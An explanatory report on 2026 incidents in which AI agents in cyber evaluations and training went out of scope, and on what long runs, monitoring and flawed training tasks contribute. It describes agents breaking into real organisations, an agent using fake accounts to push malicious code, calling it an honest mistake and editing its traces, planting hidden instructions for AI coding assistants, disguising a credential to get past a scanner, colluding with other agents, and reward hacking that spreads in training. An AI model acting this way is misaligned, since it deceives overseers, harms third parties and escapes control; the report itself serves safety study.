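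The percentages are also a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary use. The scenarios combined an impossible task, unclear permission and an environment meant to provoke the model, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions occur outside tests. The ranking of the models is somewhat more reliable than any single rate, but it also depends on how the AI model playing the environment behaved.

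### The UK institute's open connection

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could. It also had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In July 2026 it ran seven models on hacking challenges, 122 times in total, to compare an established simulated network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

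In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then guessed that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a real developer's project there without properly checking that it was related to the test. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when another developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to get the code in again. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent stopped only when it had used up its budget.

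As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to real people, some containing malicious code, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had used the accounts it left behind. AISI has found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being alert.

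AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, but AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself. One odd sign had come from the smaller model that Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to The Record, this model at one point appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering.

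Flaws in the task were partly to blame. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, so the agent could find no permitted way to win. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error. But agents also went outside the scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had also not told the agents to limit their internet use to certain purposes or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed such instructions.

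AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had a strong reason to do so before 25 July, because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July and Anthropic had stopped its own hacking evaluations on 23 July. After the incident AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and it resumed most evaluations around the start of October with new controls. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by August AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of old runs for similar behaviour.

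Outside researchers disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously. He argues that AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it, yet it still appears in models from several of them.

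Mitchell's description fits Opus 4.7, which had an open-ended instruction to hack and complied with a prohibition once it encountered one. It fits the GitHub run less well, because nobody had asked for fake identities or for a second attempt after a stranger exposed the first. Two confirmed cases also support Hobbhahn's point about several companies. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed a similar case (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

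### Better training or awareness of the test

Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the British incident on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the GitHub run and the eight other runs in which Mythos 5 went out of scope. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the GitHub run about as serious as the PyPI run.

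AISI's team tested how much Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation had affected its behaviour (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents on long runs periodically replace their full record with a summary to save space. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another AI model made up the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate tests, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope.

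After about four such additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. This agrees with Anthropic's resampling of the PyPI run, and the agreement matters because a different team studied a different incident. However, Anthropic found that a single blunt line stopped the upload, whereas AISI's 16 additions didn't stop the attacks. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic's line was in the last thing the agent had read, while AISI's facts were spread through a summary of earlier work.

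Other models showed the same mismatch between words and actions as Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. Two of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, came from OpenAI. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

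The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Anthropic thinks better alignment training is at least partly responsible for this kind of improvement. AISI thinks part of the explanation may be that Opus 5.5 more often notices that somebody may be testing its alignment, and then behaves well.

An agent that decides its targets are fake has an excuse to attack them, but the same clues may also make it suspect that its own conduct is being tested, which gives it a reason to hold back. A low attack rate could therefore come from good training, from the agent's suspicion of a test, or from both.

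Anthropic's best evidence comes from two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same midpoint. The version with more alignment training showed less biased reasoning in simulated tests. This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, but it does not rule out AISI's explanation, because the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising such tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's own documents, that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. A rise that small would hardly explain why one model often attacked in AISI's test and the other did not. But Anthropic's audits cover other situations, and awareness may be much higher in a replay of a widely reported incident.

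For the later Mythos 5.2, the figure was 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often such awareness shapes a choice but not whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell how far to discount a good result. AISI recommends that evaluators count harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence against a model even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. That seems the right rule after the PyPI incident, in which an agent repeatedly said that the real internet was simulated.

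In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model, tested before its release with its cyber classifiers off, took unsanctioned actions more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its October replay of the GitHub run because the model recognised the simulation too often for the researchers to trust the result.

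## What long runs measure and what length adds to the risk

The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during long runs with reduced safeguards. Testers still have serious reasons for such runs. A short or filtered test can understate what a determined attacker would get from a model, some problems can only be solved with long effort, and people cannot watch many thousands of agents. Published measurements give good evidence that long runs are needed, but far less evidence that they need open internet access, no monitors or tens of thousands of agents at once.

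### How hacking scores rise with the budget

Testers often limit a run by the number of tokens it uses. These tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and are unrelated to the access tokens that agents took from Hugging Face users. The count includes whatever the model rereads at each step, so a run can use tens of millions of tokens while writing far fewer.

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely changed hacking test results, because agents lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had worked with Irregular, the company that built Anthropic's test environments.

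The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace, raising the budget to 100 million tokens would add about five more points, and raising it to 200 million would add another five. Each gain costs testers more than the last, but a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens could mistake a dangerous model for a fairly harmless one. An attacker could easily afford the larger budget, since AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

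Longer attacks show a similar pattern. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack on a company. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The company attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

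This happens because an agent's token use grows with the time a human would need for the same task. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a human a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% chance of success, to be about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The past year's progress also looked about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

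AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for some comparisons. It says that success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a time horizon. A low limit can be a sensible way to compare models, as long as nobody reads the result as the most a model can do.

### Where a bigger budget does not help

Hitting a limit does not prove that an agent needed more time. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%, but Wang and colleagues note that some of the flaws the agents were given may be impossible to exploit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 paper, reports that one model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, yet a much larger budget barely improved its results. AISI had described a joint testing exercise on the same subjects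 in July 2025, so this was probably one of the older models that could not use a long run well.

The effect of extra spending also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rises unevenly with spending. On a defensive test in which agents investigate security records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some lower-scoring models. Extra spending on that test often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the crucial record.

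A larger budget seems to help most when an agent can check its own work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used hacking tests in which the agent learned whether each answer was right and could try again. This setup is generous but not unrealistic, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. The case for long runs is therefore stronger for hacking than for tasks such as medical questions, where AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

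### Which safeguards have to go

It is hard to test a model's hacking ability without removing the filters that block hacking, because GPT-5.5 scores zero on ExploitGym with them on. But a released product also has safeguards that steer an agent away from systems outside its task, and these don't necessarily stop it from attacking the assigned target.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products instead of the usual research set-up, which has only a light, generic prompt. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not separate their effects.

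A cautious prompt might also make an agent less inventive against its intended target, so the test would understate what an attacker could do. Testers can easily check this by running a sample of tasks with and without the prompt. If the scores are similar, they have no good reason to leave the prompt out.

### Internet access, monitors and parallel runs

Developers can generally measure exploit skill without giving agents access to the open internet. Wang and colleagues ran their agents behind a proxy that let them download standard software packages and build tools but blocked all other network traffic. The two strongest models still solved more than 100 tasks each. Even this limited access carries some risk, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a package store.

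The proxy was partly meant to keep agents from looking up answers. OpenAI found that most cheating in the training runs for its persistent research model involved answers from public websites or from the saved history of a project's files. Internet access can therefore make a test's score less accurate as well as making the test more dangerous to run.

The argument for access is that it makes tests more realistic. AISI connected its agents for this reason, and Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. A closed test will probably miss some abilities, since no tester can foresee every tool an agent might need. It seems to miss little on tasks like ExploitGym's, which supply the code and the flaw. It would miss more when testing whether an agent can find its own way into an unfamiliar organisation, but that test would also be the most dangerous to connect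 to real organisations.

People cannot watch all the runs, or even read them afterwards. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of transcript. The roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined after the Hugging Face intrusion were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, they would take one reader more than 30 working years. METR and Redwood had AI models do most of the reading over six days, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

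This is a reason to have software monitor runs, not to leave them unmonitored. A monitor that acts only when an agent leaves its scope does not lower the score the agent can earn within that scope. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of its evaluation logs would have helped expose the open connection sooner.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the question. McFadyen and colleagues used five runs on each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, or 355 runs per model, to find the effect of larger budgets. A few hundred or a thousand runs are usually enough to estimate an average success rate. If a model succeeds half the time, 1,000 independent runs give a margin of error of about three percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce it only to about one.

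Rare successes are harder to measure. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Covering all 898 ExploitGym tasks this way would take nearly 270,000 runs. A determined attacker might be willing to try 300 times, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has some reason to run tens of thousands of agents.

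The agents do not all have to run at the same time, however. OpenAI's agents could help one another because they were running together and shared a package store. Smaller batches would let staff examine the first results before starting more, but a hundred batches of three-day runs, run one after another, would take ten months. A reasonable compromise is to start with a small batch, which would expose the most common faults, and then add runs only where the results are still uncertain. AISI has released a tool that adds these runs automatically.

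Many short runs probably could not replace long ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones for the same total budget, and found that splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the environment keeps the agent's changes, such as coding. Hacking tasks are also of this kind. AISI hopes to predict the results of long runs from cheaper ones but still lists this as an open problem, so for now testers who want to know what an agent can do in three days have to let some agents run for that long.

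### Reasoning effort and forgotten instructions

In its July tests, OpenAI varied the reasoning effort of its agents, a setting that controls how many tokens a model can use for reasoning. Some levels were far higher than its products offer. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the unsanctioned message board. OpenAI chose the levels itself, so if each level covered the same mix of tasks, the extra effort, rather than harder tasks, explains the difference.

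Part of the effect may come from the extra time alone. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a way out of bounds in any given hour. It then has about a 21% chance of finding one within a day and a 52% chance within three days, even if its behaviour never changes.

But agents' behaviour does seem to change during a long run. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up and often turned to less legitimate methods as they went on. The Claude Opus 4.7 agent that attacked a real company had first spent about 1,800 actions on its proper target. Agents tend to try permitted methods first, so the later part of a long run may contain more dangerous attempts.

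Agents may also become worse at remembering their instructions in long runs, as OpenAI found with its models. When it trained a model specifically to remember them, the model kept to its intended behaviour for longer. OpenAI does not name a cause, but the summaries that replace an agent's full record in long runs could contribute. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, a summary replaced the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary leaves out a restriction, the agent may have no other record of it.

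If forgetting explains much of the problem, testers can reduce it by repeating the restrictions or training models to retain them, without shortening runs. Repetition would have to be frequent, because Anthropic found that a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns. Neither remedy would help with an agent that remembers a rule and breaks it, as many agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

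### The tasks that no model had solved

Hard tasks made the effect of length much worse. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, 93 would have come from the 198 unsolved tasks (47% of them) and 7 from the other 700 (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as another task. This ratio doesn't depend on the total number of tasks discussed. Allowing for rounding in the 93%, it lies between about 44 and 51.

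METR reports that ExploitGym's designers think 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the given flaw. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved tasks. Both figures can be right because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, so an agent could solve some of these tasks by using a different flaw.

The factor of 47 also partly reflects the effect of time. An agent that solves its task stops, but an agent with an impossible task can keep searching until its budget runs out, so it has both a motive to cheat and more time to find a way. The figure does not separate the two effects, but the agent that started the main board had already concluded that its task was impossible.

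It seems better to keep the 198 tasks that every model fails, but to run them in smaller numbers, with a limited budget and an accepted way to give up. The tasks do not help to compare today's models, but a new model solving one would be among the most important results the test could produce, and testers would miss it if they dropped the tasks. They also cannot be sure which tasks are impossible, since Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every one. When researchers offered Anthropic's research model a way to give up in a replay, the model took it every time.

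### OpenAI's long-running model

Persistence also produces results that people want. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI then let a limited number of its staff use the model under monitoring.

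In one internal evaluation, the model took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a training adjustment that gave a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, participants submit their results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. The sandbox was supposed to block this, and earlier models had given up on that step. This model looked for a weakness for about an hour, found one and submitted its result to the public project.

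OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Claude found OpenAI's submission and built on it. The leak was fairly harmless, and the conflicting instructions partly explain it, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

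In another case, without such a conflict, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past it, and stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable on its own even though the sequence was not.

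Because of such incidents, OpenAI paused the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to act without permission less often, added a monitor that reads whole runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

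The "low severity" of some missed cases depended on luck. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it could take effect. In another, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed.

### What limited use can reveal

OpenAI argues from this experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a long-running model will do, because test conditions never quite match real use. It says a developer should follow its tests with limited, monitored use, and be ready to pause the model and turn each new failure into a test.

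The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using its agents more widely within the company. Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs with network access in a short time. A one-day review cannot include a complete three-day run, so the institute argues that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring.

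The main objection is that the developer learns from a failure in real use only after it has happened. OpenAI limited the number of people who could use its model, but one agent with a route to the internet can affect people far outside that group. The method is sound when failures are small and reversible, but much less attractive for agents that can break into other companies, because the harm from a single failure may outweigh what the developer learns from it.

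It also depends on monitoring that works. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argues that agents' ability to pursue goals is outpacing the systems meant to supervise them. OpenAI published its argument on 20 July, the same day its staff realised that other OpenAI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had been running without the monitors OpenAI was recommending.

OpenAI makes a good argument for monitored use after testing, and it says that tests before release remain essential. The argument does not support long runs that neither a person nor a monitor is watching, because a developer cannot learn from a failure it does not notice.

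### The risk in another 10,000 runs

In its first scan of its hacking evaluations, Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This seems to give an estimate of how often long runs go wrong. If each new run had the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 more runs would be 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000, or about 35%.

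But the six runs were not independent. In four of them, the same model attempted the same evaluation with the same prompt and could reach the same real company. If one of these four runs went wrong, the others were much more likely to go wrong too.

Counting the four runs as one event is more realistic and leaves three events in all. The chance of at least one new event in 10,000 runs then falls from 35% to about 19%. The expected number of bad runs stays at about 0.43, because events are less frequent but each involves two bad runs on average.

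The estimate also becomes less certain, relative to its size, when there are fewer independent events. With six, the usual 95% range for the chance of an incident is about 14% to 60%, so the upper end is about four times the lower. With three, the range is about 4% to 46%, and the upper end is more than ten times the lower.

Even three may be too many. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and all four happened in evaluations from the same partner that were online because of the same misunderstanding. In that sense, Anthropic observed one fault with several consequences. The risk in the next 10,000 runs depends mostly on whether a similar fault is present. It could be far below 19% if the environments are properly sealed, or close to 100% if the runs include the faulty evaluation. If four out of 100 runs of that evaluation had gone wrong, for example, another 100 under the same conditions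 would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one more incident.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents in AISI's tests took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That is roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first scan. The two rates are not fully comparable, because AISI included actions such as deceiving people, while Anthropic counted break-ins. But a gap this large must come mainly from the test conditions, including AISI's open connection, its faulty instructions and the strength of the models it tested.

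Counting runs also hides the effect of length. Anthropic's bad runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, but a ten-minute run counts just as much in the total of 141,006. If many of the runs were short, the rate for long ones is higher than one in 23,500. A more useful estimate would count the hours agents worked, separately for each evaluation and model, and record whether the agent had any route to the internet.

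## What training on exploits and flawed tasks does to a model

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their training records for the source of the behaviour. Most of their findings concern flawed tasks, which are easy to confuse with training in hacking skills.

Exploit-training is reinforcement learning on tasks that reward finding and using software flaws, such as turning a known browser flaw into a working exploit. If the scoring is sound, the agent is rewarded only for doing this within the task's scope, and it learns a skill the developer wanted. A flawed task can be about anything, including spreadsheets. Its scoring may let the agent pass without doing the work, or the task may be broken so that the agent can pass only by cheating. Either way, the agent learns to raise its score by any method that works.

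A single task can involve exploits and also be flawed. In the ExploitGym test, 31% of the flags that Claude Mythos Preview captured, and 43% of GPT-5.5's, did not count because the agent had not used the assigned vulnerability. A developer that trained a model on such tasks and rewarded every flag would reward those runs too. Switching to a nearby vulnerability, as most of these agents did, is a mild form of cheating. But a scorer that checks only the flag would give the same reward to an agent that stole the flag from the scoring system.

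### How a reward strengthens a shortcut

OpenAI found a clear example in the training of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In one task, an agent had to write its own version of a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and check whether the two programs' outputs matched. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to where the original was stored, copied the program exactly into its submission, and received a reward for it.

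The training step then reinforced everything the agent had done in that run, including searching for a weakness and deciding to use it. The next time the model gets a similar task, it is a little more likely to start by looking for the hidden program.

A simplified calculation shows how fast copying can spread. Suppose a model copies in 1% of its attempts and works honestly in the other 99%. Copying always succeeds, while honest work succeeds 10% of the time because the task is hard. Each approach's share of the next round equals its share of the successes in this one. In 1,000 attempts, 10 copied answers and 99 honest ones succeed, so the model copies in 10/109, or about 9%, of the next round. The odds of copying rise tenfold with every round, so copying reaches about half of all attempts after two rounds and 99% after four. Real training shifts the model in the same direction but in much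 smaller steps.

Cheating spreads faster on harder tasks. If honest work succeeded 90% of the time, copying would take about 44 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If it could never succeed, only cheating would be rewarded, which makes broken tasks especially harmful in training, even when the developer broke them by accident.

Reviewers can slow the process by giving a zero to the copying they catch. But in this example, copying keeps spreading as long as it escapes detection more often than honest work succeeds. Honest work succeeds 10% of the time, so reviewers would have to catch more than 90% of the copying to stop its growth. A developer can lower that threshold by deducting points for cheating, but must then also avoid punishing honest runs by mistake.

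The same thing happens in small experiments. In *Steering RL Training*, a model learned to use a loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run the researchers observed. It then cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. The researchers tried several countermeasures, including monitors, but in some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor as well.

### What OpenAI's training records show

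For its review after the intrusion, OpenAI examined reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. During one training run for the persistent research model that led the attack, the model also probed its surroundings for unauthorised routes more and more often. This probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection it expected was missing or broken.

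One of these tasks asked an agent to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make the post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than the task required, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. OpenAI reports that the model received a reward in cases like this. The task did not involve hacking, and a working time setting would probably have prevented the problem.

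OpenAI also looked for unauthorised messages between agents. The overall rate of these messages stayed roughly constant during the training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training, in which it had taught its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents improvised a channel when the tool was off. An agent might leave a note in a shared system as a reminder to itself, and another agent that found the note could infer that other agents were present. This is also relevant to exploit-training, because OpenAI had deliberately rewarded the skill that later spread.

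Reinforcement probably explains at least part of the increase, because OpenAI documented individual cases in which the agent went out of bounds and got the reward. The rising rate alone does not prove this, since models become more capable during training and may find more openings even if they are no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI had also used hindsight to improve its review so that it would detect behaviour like that in the intrusion.

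The line between cheating and good work is not always clear. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a capable agent to find unexpected shortcuts. A scoring program can't easily distinguish a clever solution from a forbidden one if both produce the right answer.

Besides specific shortcuts, a model may learn to form a picture of whatever is grading it and adapt its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards. OpenAI's alignment blog calls this "reward-seeking". The grader might be a scoring program in training or a monitor after release. Versions of several leading models saved during training reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting. A reward-seeking model could cheat on a task it has never seen, because it looks for whatever that task's grader will accept.

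### Anthropic's 80 flawed environments

To test directly whether cheating in training leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments that a model could cheat in (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Models had already cheated in some of these environments during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that others were open to cheating.

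When the researchers then tested the trained model in simulations, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems inside and outside the simulated company. It would also tamper with the calculation of its own reward, and give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. In some tests it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

Anthropic also ran the hacking simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its released models. None misbehaved to the same degree as the model trained to cheat. The difference was clearest in a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, which Anthropic described in its September assessment. The agent had a hacking task with no honest solution, and other agents had left notes on a message board explaining how to carry out the attack. The exploits were deliberately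 easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The model trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while all eight released models did so in 0%.

The error range on the 38% is roughly 26% to 52%, which is what about 50 runs would give. If each released model also had about 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 7%, which is well below the 26% at the low end of the range for the model trained to cheat.

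The experiment is good evidence that training on cheatable tasks can make a model willing to carry out long attacks. It is stronger evidence than OpenAI's review because it compares the same model before and after a known change. The cheating is the most likely cause of the difference, because the trained model was clearly trying to get high scores. The comparison alone does not prove this, since the 80 environments may have other features in common.

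Anthropic chose the 80 environments because models could cheat in them, whereas normal training mixes a smaller share of flawed tasks with many sound ones. The 38% therefore doesn't estimate how an ordinary model would behave. The released models had also learned from imperfect environments, and none of them attacked. Anthropic believes that its work finding and repairing flawed environments is a major reason for this. The experiment makes that plausible, but it doesn't show how many flawed tasks a training mix can contain before the model starts to attack.

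Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers at AISI tried to reproduce this result with models that anyone can download (Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They trained four models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they left the loopholes out of the prompt and instead trained the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents that described them.

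All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings, despite the instruction not to. Two learned to cheat in the second. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. One of the worst models tried to frame a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of runs on the others. In two of the four models, reading the invented documents alone increased misbehaviour, before any reinforcement learning.

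As a control, Golechha and colleagues gave models the same training with the loopholes closed. One model trained with the loopholes open clearly behaved worse than its control. For another, the difference was less certain because the control had also become slightly worse. The researchers suggest that larger models might show a stronger effect, but they have not tested this thoroughly. Models seem to learn to cheat quite reliably if a task allows it, but the spread to other kinds of harm depends on the model and the details of its training.

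They also found that a common training setting, which penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, could hide cheating. Models trained with it still learned to cheat, but their chain of thought more often described an honest attempt to solve the task. A developer who looked for cheating only in the chain of thought could miss these cases.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

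Agents can also do harmful things in training that no known reward explains. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case during the training of ROME, an agent developed by a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

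The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations came back at irregular times in several runs. The researchers compared the firewall's records with their own and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had been mining cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. In the most striking case, it had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the servers' defences. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

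*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way for the agent to achieve a high score. *Let It Flow* does not report that mining raised the score, whereas the reward is known in the case of the copied library. Live Science also says it is unclear where the idea of mining came from, and suggests that the training data may have covered it.

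ROME is therefore strong evidence that training runs need supervision, but only weak evidence that rewards teach agents to break rules. The team discovered the agent's behaviour through a firewall, not through its training metrics. It responded by building training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding task that might nudge the agent towards changing protected system files as a quick solution. It paired these tasks with example runs that avoided the hazards, for use in later training.

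### Reviewing and stopping the training itself

A developer that notices a bad habit during training can stop and return to an earlier saved version of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had picked up a habit of addressing notes to "the reviewer" from tasks that mentioned one, and had begun doing so in its code and replies on tasks that didn't. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version that had not learned these behaviours.

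The three-day loss was fairly small for a large training run only because Anthropic noticed the problem early. In an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did not detect a tendency to cheat until late in training. OpenAI recognised some of the cheating behind the Hugging Face incident only in its review afterwards.

Anthropic built better tools after Sonnet 3.7 and eventually had software review all its environments before and during training. By spring 2026, however, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Software could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide whether the problem was real. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. It tries hard to avoid this, because rewarding or penalising the written reasoning could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning.

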